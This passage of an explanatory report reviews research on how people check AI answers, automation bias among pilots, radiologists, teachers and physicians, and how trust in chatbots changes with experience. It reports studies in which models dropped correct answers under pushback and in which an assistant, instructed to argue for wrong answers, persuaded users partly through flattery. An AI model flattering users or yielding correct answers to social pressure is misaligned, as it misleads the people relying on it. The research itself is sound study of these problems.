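Chatbots appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. A person reviewed about 20 of the appeals that software had flagged and found that only two-thirds were real. Applying that rate to the whole collection lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is about 16 times the share with a web address. But the saved conversations may have lost links that users could see on screen, so the true gap could be smaller. An answer that mentions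 "studies" without naming one takes more work to check, because the user first has to find out which studies those are.

The 28.7% figure measures how often people show doubt in the chat, not how often they check answers. The records leave out clicks on sources and other checks made outside the chat, and they are more likely to miss checks that confirm an answer. For example, someone whose pharmacist disagrees with the chatbot may come back and say so, which counts as a challenge. If the pharmacist agrees, the person may carry on with the conversation, which counts as accepting the answer, or leave without replying. The records also exclude answers that got no reply, including the last answer in many conversations.

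The AI model's labels were also imperfect. In a sample, one human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

### When the work looks finished

People seem to question AI less when it gives them something that looks finished. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used its own models to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. All the conversations had several exchanges, and 12.3% produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

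| Behaviour | Difference when the conversation produced an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

People gave more instructions when they wanted a finished product, but asked fewer questions about whether it was right. The work may have looked so polished that they saw no need to check it further. They may also have cared less about facts, since someone designing a web page may mainly want it to look good and work. Or they may have checked outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Anthropic raises all three explanations, but its data can't distinguish between them.

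Running a program is often a better check than asking Claude to explain it. It takes little effort and quickly reveals mistakes that make the program crash, but it is much worse at revealing mistakes that produce believable wrong results. For example, a program that calculates tax at last year's rate will run without errors, and its user will notice the mistake only if they compare that rate with the current one.

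People checked answers more often when they kept refining the work, which they did in 85.7% of conversations. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users in the rest, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation for this reason, but says it doesn't know whether refining leads people to check.

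Conversation length could explain much of the difference. Anthropic recorded only whether each behaviour appeared at all, and a longer conversation has more chances for it to appear. If users had a 5% chance of questioning Claude in each message, about 10% would do so at least once in two messages and about 40% in ten. Questioning an answer is also one way of refining it, so the two measures may partly overlap.

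### Asking again or looking elsewhere

Biswas and Lin count asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" as checking, but it is very different from opening an official notice. The notice doesn't depend on the chatbot, so it can be right when the chatbot is wrong. A chatbot that reconsiders without looking anything up has no new evidence except that the user seems doubtful.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested how models respond to such doubt. They gave four models 200 math and reasoning questions, without outside tools, and replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" In a separate test, they replied to the same answers with "You are wrong!"

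| Model | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected after "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
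| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

Most wrong answers stayed wrong whichever follow-up the models got. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 also gave up more than half of its right answers. That was more than the number of wrong answers it had to correct, so most of its changes were away from a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fairly steady when asked if it was sure, but gave up 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may respond differently, but users can't tell from a single reply which pattern a model follows.

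The painkiller example shows how little such a check can achieve. Suppose that a chatbot, when asked if it is sure, withdraws 15% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, roughly the rates at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected wrong answers and lost right ones. If its advice had a 5% chance of being wrong and it stands by that advice, the chance falls only to about 4.6%. If instead a pharmacist who catches 95% of errors and never rejects correct advice agrees with the chatbot, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Asking the chatbot again takes almost no effort, so it may pass the rule's test, but people may take the reply as a reason to skip the call, which is still worth about £87.

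Arguing with a chatbot isn't an independent check either, because people learn little about whether they are right by getting it to agree with them. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions and, after each correct answer, showed the model an argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. They might have abandoned fewer if the researchers hadn't turned off their step-by-step reasoning.

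Starting a new chat may not help when a model repeats a mistake. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this on 81 factual questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly twice. Further requests for an answer corrected two of the errors, and a fresh chat corrected none. Asking again would probably work more often on a wider selection of errors, since the model had already repeated each of these once.

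Outside evidence made much more difference. Tran gave several small models a sentence retrieved from a document. The models corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, but no more than 16% when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also sometimes made the models abandon correct answers. Many current chatbots can search the web, so asking one to find and quote an official source may be much more useful than asking if it is sure. But the chatbot may misread the source or choose a bad one, and users won't know unless they open the source themselves.

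### How often people open the sources

People rarely open the sources that Google cites in its AI summaries, called AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 US adults.

| What people did after viewing a page of Google results | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | Not applicable |
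| Clicked a link in the search results | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences between the two columns remained after the researchers controlled for who was searching and for several features of the query, such as its length. But they didn't assign the overviews at random, so the overviews may not have caused all of the difference. They also counted only clicks on the first three sources cited, and considered a session over once the person left the browser for five seconds, even if the person had gone to check elsewhere.

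Many searches are about things like the year a film came out, which are seldom worth checking under the rule, so a rate of 1% doesn't necessarily mean people are careless. It would be more useful to compare clicks on trivial questions with clicks on questions where a mistake could have serious consequences. People checked much more often in the experiments on sources and checking tools, where they had few answers to consider.

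People who get news from chatbots report opening sources more often. In a survey across 27 markets, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of all respondents always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Among those users, the figure was 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in the UK say they click through to links. That figure comes from a study for AOP, a publishers' association whose members lose income when people don't click.

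These surveys and the browsing data measure different things. Someone can say they often open sources and still open them for only a small share of their questions, and people may overstate a habit that sounds responsible. People also click on sources for reasons other than checking an answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that, among chatbot users who clicked through to news, 51% told the Reuters Institute they wanted more detail and 44% said they wanted to verify facts. Respondents could give more than one reason.

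About a third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them how reliable a news source is. This can be sensible, but it isn't an independent check if the same chatbot recommended the source.

Opening a link checks an answer only if the reader compares the page with the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a 2026 study of news chatbots, found that how often chatbots cited sources did not indicate how accurate they were. It also cites other research that found citations that did not support the claims beside them.

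AI answers sometimes include no links to sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 of them (9%) cited no sources. Overviews were less likely to cite sources when the questions were longer, more complex or riskier. People who wanted to check an uncited answer had to find a source themselves, even for some of the questions where a mistake could do the most harm.

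## Why reviewers miss AI errors

Hospitals and schools often have someone check an AI's output, such as a radiologist who confirms its reading of a scan or a teacher who approves the grade it proposes. Unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question, these reviewers know the subject and have a duty to look for mistakes. They still miss many errors, for reasons that psychologists first studied in aircraft cockpits.

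### Two kinds of error in the cockpit

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots of highly automated aircraft, trace two kinds of error to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's message instead of looking for themselves. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer approves a chatbot's wrong dose. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it, as when a reviewer doesn't notice that a chatbot left out a dangerous drug interaction.

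Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives wrong instructions. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target in a simple flight simulator while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

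Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted them. Yet they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events overall, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, so an employer who looked only at the total would not notice the new errors.

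The students overrelied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they believed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so too much trust doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

In another experiment by Skitka, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students working alone. Telling people they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. This may be because people can learn to check a message when it appears, but when the aid misses an event, there is no message to check.

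The co-pilots in these pairs also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have kept them from watching the gauges. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how much such competing tasks matter. Forty people steered and managed fuel in flight simulations while an automated system checked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

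After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose system varied in reliability. The changes may have reminded the second group to keep looking. But people who only had to monitor the system caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also finds that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A reviewer who approves AI answers between other jobs is in a similar position.

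### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether wrong suggestions mislead experts. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how likely cancer is. Next to each mammogram, they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

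| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between the columns doesn't measure the harm done by wrong ratings, because nobody read the mammograms without the supposed AI. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers acknowledged this. Correct ratings may have raised the scores in the middle column, and some of the 12 mammograms with wrong ratings may have been hard to read anyway.

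When the supposed AI was right, radiologists at all three levels of experience did about equally well. When it was wrong, the most experienced were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore miss how much they differed in skill. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a rating that was too high, which in practice could lead to unnecessary tests.

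### Cancers the AI failed to mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examines omission errors. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that with AI they paused to look at slightly fewer points on these images, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47.

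The AI's false alarms had no such effect. On 14 cases without cancer that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly found no cancer 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it as suspicious without AI, but two did so when they could see the AI's marks.

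However, the AI may not be responsible for all of the fall from 71% to 39%, because everyone read the cases without AI first. If the readers had become more reluctant to call women back for further tests in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms regardless of what the AI did.

Nearly half of the AI's results in this test were wrong, unlike in normal screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two people reading each mammogram, and AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial counted both the cancers that the AI helped readers find and any it led them to miss, so it is much better evidence of the overall effect. The experiment by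 Taib and colleagues is more useful for predicting what readers may do when the AI fails.

### Teachers and a planted grade

Radiologists may follow a wrong rating because they can't tell that it is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested an error that was much easier to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the proposed grade was three points too low. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so the proposed grade was three points too high. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI, then asked each teacher for their own grade.

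| Proposed grade | Average remaining error, colleague's label | Average remaining error, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Three points too lenient | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

When the grade was too harsh, the remaining error was 0.30 points larger under the AI label than under the colleague's label, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. That is 22% more than the 1.39 points that remained under the colleague's label. Without the adjustment, the difference is about 14%.

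When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference to the remaining error. The estimate was imprecise, and the label could have made the error anywhere from 0.63 points smaller to 0.41 points larger. In an analysis of all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

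The AI label accounts for only a small part of the error the teachers left uncorrected. Even when they thought a colleague had given the grade, nearly half of the error remained if the grade was harsh, and almost two-thirds if it was lenient. Some teachers may have thought the five answers deserved unequal credit. Others may have hurried, since their only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

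The teachers rated the AI as a less able grader than the colleague, so their deference to its harsh grades is puzzling. Goulas and colleagues estimate that beliefs about the grader's ability explain about 73% of the effect, and suggest that harshness can seem like a sign of competence. The average ratings only partly fit this explanation, because teachers still rated the AI below the colleague when the grade was harsh, though the gap was smaller than when it was lenient. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have rated the AI more favourably to justify having left its grade alone.

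The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among the others. These differences are uncertain because the estimates for some groups overlap. But they give schools no reason to assume that the teachers most comfortable with technology will be the best at catching its mistakes.

### Physicians with training in AI

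In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

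| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Averaged over all six cases and after statistical adjustment, the planted errors lowered physicians' reasoning scores by 14.0 percentage points and the share of correct diagnoses by 18.3 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was presumably larger among those who read the advice.

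Sánchez points out that every physician in the trial had received the training, so we don't know how untrained physicians would have done, and the results don't show that the training was useless. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, examines what might protect them from bad advice.

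Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why access to the model helped so little.

### Why reviewers go along with errors

Calling all of these failures "overreliance" can hide their causes. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term can lead to ineffective remedies, because training and new procedures don't address every reason people seem to rely too much on a machine.

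One possible cause is anchoring, which means starting from a suggested answer and adjusting it too little. The teachers' grades fit this explanation, since much of the error remained whichever label they saw. But Goulas and colleagues didn't have any group grade the same exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from anchoring.

Anchoring on the AI's answer may not be the main reason reviewers miss its errors, because deciding before they see the answer seems to help only a little. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI. The researchers had secretly shifted the AI's ratings by one category in 30% of cases. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed 36.1% of the shifted ratings. When they gave their own rating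 first, they still abandoned a correct one for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of the shifted cases.

The 36.1% may include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, while the 33.9% counts only cases they had first rated correctly. The experiment had only six radiologists, too few to settle the matter, but it shows that a reviewer can form a correct opinion independently and then give it up.

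Reviewers may also defer to a machine because they believe it is more capable than they are, but people defer to other people too. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Deference can't explain why the students in the flight simulator followed the aid, because they knew the gauges and map were more reliable.

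Divided attention is a more likely explanation for the students, who had to keep following a target with the joystick, than for the teachers, who had just one exercise to grade and a list of which answers were correct. An employer could reduce the problem by giving reviewers fewer competing tasks, but this wouldn't help those who see a mistake and hesitate to overrule the AI.

Other errors are hard to recognise even when reviewers pay full attention and don't defer to the machine. For example, a mammogram rating that is wrong by one category may look reasonable. The effort of checking may matter here, as it did in the maze experiments. Sánchez suggests it could explain why AI has helped more with spotting abnormalities, where a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked area, than with open-ended diagnosis. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

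### When errors become rare

In all the experiments on mammograms and diagnoses, the AI's advice contained many errors. A good AI makes far fewer, which changes how often a reviewer's objections are correct. Suppose a clinic employs someone to review 1,000 of a chatbot's answers about medicines. The reviewer flags 70% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones.

| | 200 wrong answers in 1,000 | 10 wrong answers in 1,000 |
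|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 | 7 |
| Correct answers flagged | 40 | 49.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 12% |
| Wrong answers missed | 60 | 3 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. When only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, most flags are false alarms because there are 990 correct answers to flag by mistake.

If the answers are all yes or no, reversing a correct one makes it wrong. A clinic that reversed every flagged answer would cut errors from 200 to 100 in the first case but raise them from 10 to about 52 in the second. With this reviewer, reversing every flagged answer helps only if more than about one in 15 of the chatbot's answers are wrong. When errors are rarer, the clinic needs to check each flagged answer against another source before changing it.

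Automated alarms can have the same problem. Sánchez describes a commercial system that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which makes such a failure rate hard to notice.

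Reviewers who learn that seven in eight of their flags are false alarms may start flagging less. Suppose the clinic's reviewer now flags only 0.5% of correct answers but catches only 40% of the wrong ones. With 10 errors in 1,000 answers, the reviewer would raise about nine flags, and four would be right. A manager who looked only at the flags would see their accuracy rise from 12% to about 45%, but the reviewer would miss six errors instead of three.

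People also miss rare targets when they search images. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They gave up searching sooner when targets were rare. Some of these misses may have been hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that rarity no longer mattered in a simpler search when people could correct a response they had just given. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it still mattered in harder, baggage-like images, even when people could make corrections.

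This research suggests a problem with the experiments on AI errors. Reading a chatbot's answers is different from searching a bag for a knife, but if rarity has a similar effect on reviewers, they may miss a larger share of a good system's errors than they did in experiments where 30% or more of the advice was wrong. They would still miss fewer errors in total, because a good system makes fewer.

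A better system's remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, since developers can find and fix obvious ones more easily. Suppose the clinic's 200 wrong answers are 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. The reviewer catches 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones, which is 70% overall. A new version of the chatbot makes no obvious errors and only 10 subtle ones. The reviewer's detection rate falls from 70% to 45%, even though the reviewer is as careful and skilled as before.

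Reviewers may also lose skill if they rarely have to work without AI. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before they started using AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study only compared the two periods, so differences between the patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the fall.

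This doesn't make the older chatbot safer for the clinic, because the reviewer would miss 60 of its errors but only five or six of the new version's. The new version would do more damage only if the errors the reviewer missed were, on average, about 11 times as harmful as those missed with the older one. That could happen if it gave wrong answers mainly about unusual and dangerous drug combinations, so the clinic would need to know which errors remained as well as how many.

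## How trust changes with experience

A clinic could log its chatbot's errors to learn which answers to doubt, but most people have only their memory of how earlier answers turned out. Trust that comes from experience with a system is called learned trust. Experience doesn't always bring this trust closer to the system's real accuracy.

### What a user has to find out

To learn how far to trust a chatbot, people have to find out which of its answers were right and connect the results with the kinds of questions they asked.

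A simple model illustrates why it matters whether users find out about errors, though people don't necessarily think this way. Suppose a user initially trusts a chatbot as much as if it had given them nine right answers and one wrong one. They expect it to be right 90% of the time, and they add each result they learn about to this tally (a form of Bayesian updating). If they then learn that four answers were wrong, the tally becomes nine right out of 14, and they expect the chatbot to be right 64% of the time. If they never learn about those four errors, they still expect 90%.

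Four right answers would have raised the expectation only to 93%, because trust that starts high has little room to rise. Firmly held trust also falls more slowly. After four errors, a user whose starting tally was 90 right answers out of 100 would still expect 87% of answers to be right.

Experience can also make users trust an AI system too much if they count an answer as right whenever nothing seems to go wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its user notices only a quarter of the errors. After 100 answers, the user will have counted 95 as right, when only 80 were.

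A single tally can also mislead people. If all four errors were about rare drug pairs, the user might start to doubt the chatbot's answers about common pairs too. Separate tallies for rare and common pairs would avoid this, but each would grow slowly.

People can sometimes judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, even if they never learn which answers were right. Suppose someone is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent of the adviser's. They will agree with a 90% accurate adviser 70% of the time and with a 60% accurate one 55% of the time. But if they are only guessing, they will agree with either adviser half the time, so they learn nothing from agreement on the questions where they most need help.

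### Five conversations with the same adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test whether people learn from a chatbot's record. In the first, 123 psychology students at a US university answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The researchers chose hard questions, and students got 49% right on average, about the same as guessing.

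Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time (the helpful assistant), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). After each conversation, students answered the question again and learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student, and it was right about half the time, however often it had been right before.

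The second experiment was the same except that students never learned the correct answers. In the third, the researchers randomly chose which students would learn them, and dropped the mixed assistant. They also made the fifth question much harder to argue about by choosing the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer there.

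| Fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Followed helpful assistant | Followed mixed assistant | Followed unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student confident and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Student confident and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

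Students who learned the correct answers followed the helpful assistant much more than the unhelpful one. Those who didn't learn them followed both at similar rates (38% and 48%), and the difference could be due to chance. They also couldn't learn much from how often the assistant agreed with them, because the researchers had arranged for it to agree with each student in two of the first four conversations, and for each student to have been right on two of the four questions.

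Outcome feedback didn't always protect people from wrong advice. Seeing that an adviser has a good record is a sound reason to trust it, but can also make people more likely to follow its next mistake. In the third experiment, 67% of students who had seen the helpful assistant proved right four times followed its one wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. The feedback had also shown students that two of their own confident answers were wrong, which may have made them more willing to give up another.

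Jones and colleagues are concerned that students in the first experiment followed the unhelpful assistant 61% of the time even though they knew it had made four errors. This may have been fairly reasonable, because the students were nearly guessing on the fifth question. The researchers estimate that they would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance. The user in the simple model would also follow the assistant, because an expected accuracy of 64% is better than a guess. But that user would keep an answer they were almost certain of, as most students did in the third experiment when they knew the assistant's record was bad.

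In the simple model, the assistant's errors are honest mistakes. But four wrong answers out of four could also mean that it is deliberately misleading the user, in which case the best response to a two-choice question is to pick the other answer. The students didn't infer that the unhelpful assistant was misleading them on purpose. They rated it about equally likely that it was mistaken (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The two ratings were also similar for the helpful assistant (4.3 and 4.2).

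### Noticing errors without learning from them

Students without outcome feedback noticed some of the false claims. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Yet those who had resisted the unhelpful assistant's claims were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

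Students' opinions of the assistant sometimes matched its reliability better than their behaviour did. In the second experiment, they correctly reported that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, but they followed advice from both equally. In the first, they rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still followed its last piece of advice.

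Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but were not clearly harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The assistants succeeded more often in conversations where they flattered the student. Flattery may have helped to persuade students, or the assistants may have flattered students who were already changing their minds.

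These students had little reason to resist, because they earned nothing for correct answers. They also had only five short conversations, all in one sitting. Daily users have far more experience, and they usually get some feedback, but not the correct answer after every question. Few real chatbots are wrong every time, so the results with the unhelpful assistant are better evidence of what people fail to notice than of how often ordinary chatbots mislead them.

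### AI and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, using US adults recruited online instead of students. The researchers analysed the decisions of 263 people, some advised by OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and the rest by other participants. The human advisers also had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Everyone receiving advice learned the correct answer after each conversation.

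Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI had this advantage from the first conversation, before it could build a good record. When the adviser disagreed with them in that conversation, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the human 50%. By the fifth conversation, they followed a helpful AI 90% of the time, which was not a statistically significant rise.

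Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. They also note that their starting figure was too high, because the AI was right more often in the first conversations they used than in the last. In a fairer comparison, people followed the AI 74% of the time at first and 90% after it had been helpful. A good record may therefore build some trust, although this result depends on which conversations the researchers compare.

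A good record helped human advisers much less than it helped the AI. In the last conversation, people followed a helpful human 51% of the time and one with a mixed record 45%, compared with 90% and 55% for the AI. Many of the human advisers didn't understand the answers they had to defend, and one told a participant that Mount Everest wasn't a mile tall. Even when the answer was right, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

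The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow a chatbot more readily than a doctor or a physics teacher. It also doesn't show the effect of an AI label, because the researchers called every adviser "an advisor". Most people with an AI adviser guessed that it was an AI, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long.

### When the results teach the wrong lesson

Outcome feedback can mislead people who count how often advice works and ignore how much they gain or lose. Suppose one option always pays £3, and another pays £4 nine times out of ten but loses £20 the tenth time. The second option is better 90% of the time, but it pays only £1.60 on average.

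*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants. The researchers first collected advice from people with experience of the task, who tended to favour options that were better most of the time, even when those options paid less on average. Other participants then chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they didn't know, with advice from these people and from algorithms. They learned to prefer whichever adviser recommended options that were better most of the time, and this often reversed their initial preference for a human or an algorithm. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser that was.

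A programmer could learn the same lesson from a coding assistant that saves ten minutes on each of nine tasks and causes a four-hour problem on the tenth. The programmer loses a net two and a half hours over the ten tasks, but usually sees the assistant help.

Some people don't react much to results. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose lotteries for them. They mostly stuck with their initial decision about whether to delegate. A round that paid nothing made them more likely to abandon an algorithm that tried to predict their preferences, but not one that maximised the average payoff. Ignoring a single bad result can be sensible, since a good choice of lottery can still pay nothing.

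### After a visible error

In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the people who rejected an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes chose only once, so it isn't clear whether their reluctance would have lasted.

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people received investment advice over a series of game days, and the adviser failed visibly on day seven. Adoption of the advice then fell back to about its starting level, at 54% for an algorithm that gave no explanation and 56% for a human. By day ten it had recovered to 65% for the algorithm and 58% for the human, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

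A fall in trust doesn't necessarily mean that trust has become better calibrated. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) found that people's trust in an AI system declined over 15 examples, but the researchers couldn't reliably estimate whether it had moved closer to the level the system warranted. The decline was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for what each group had learned about the system's limitations.

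Chatbots often apologise when a user points out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people generally preferred apologies that explained the error over routine or sympathetic ones, but they disagreed about which apology was best when the chatbot had invented a fact. The study measured which apologies people liked, and an apology people like may do nothing to prevent later errors.

Research on robots suggests that words can only partly repair trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also describes an experiment in which none of them fully restored trust after repeated errors, though the robot kept making mistakes, so people had good reason to stay wary. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that verbal repairs become less effective as errors accumulate, and that a broken promise reduces trust in a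 robot more than simpler repairs do.

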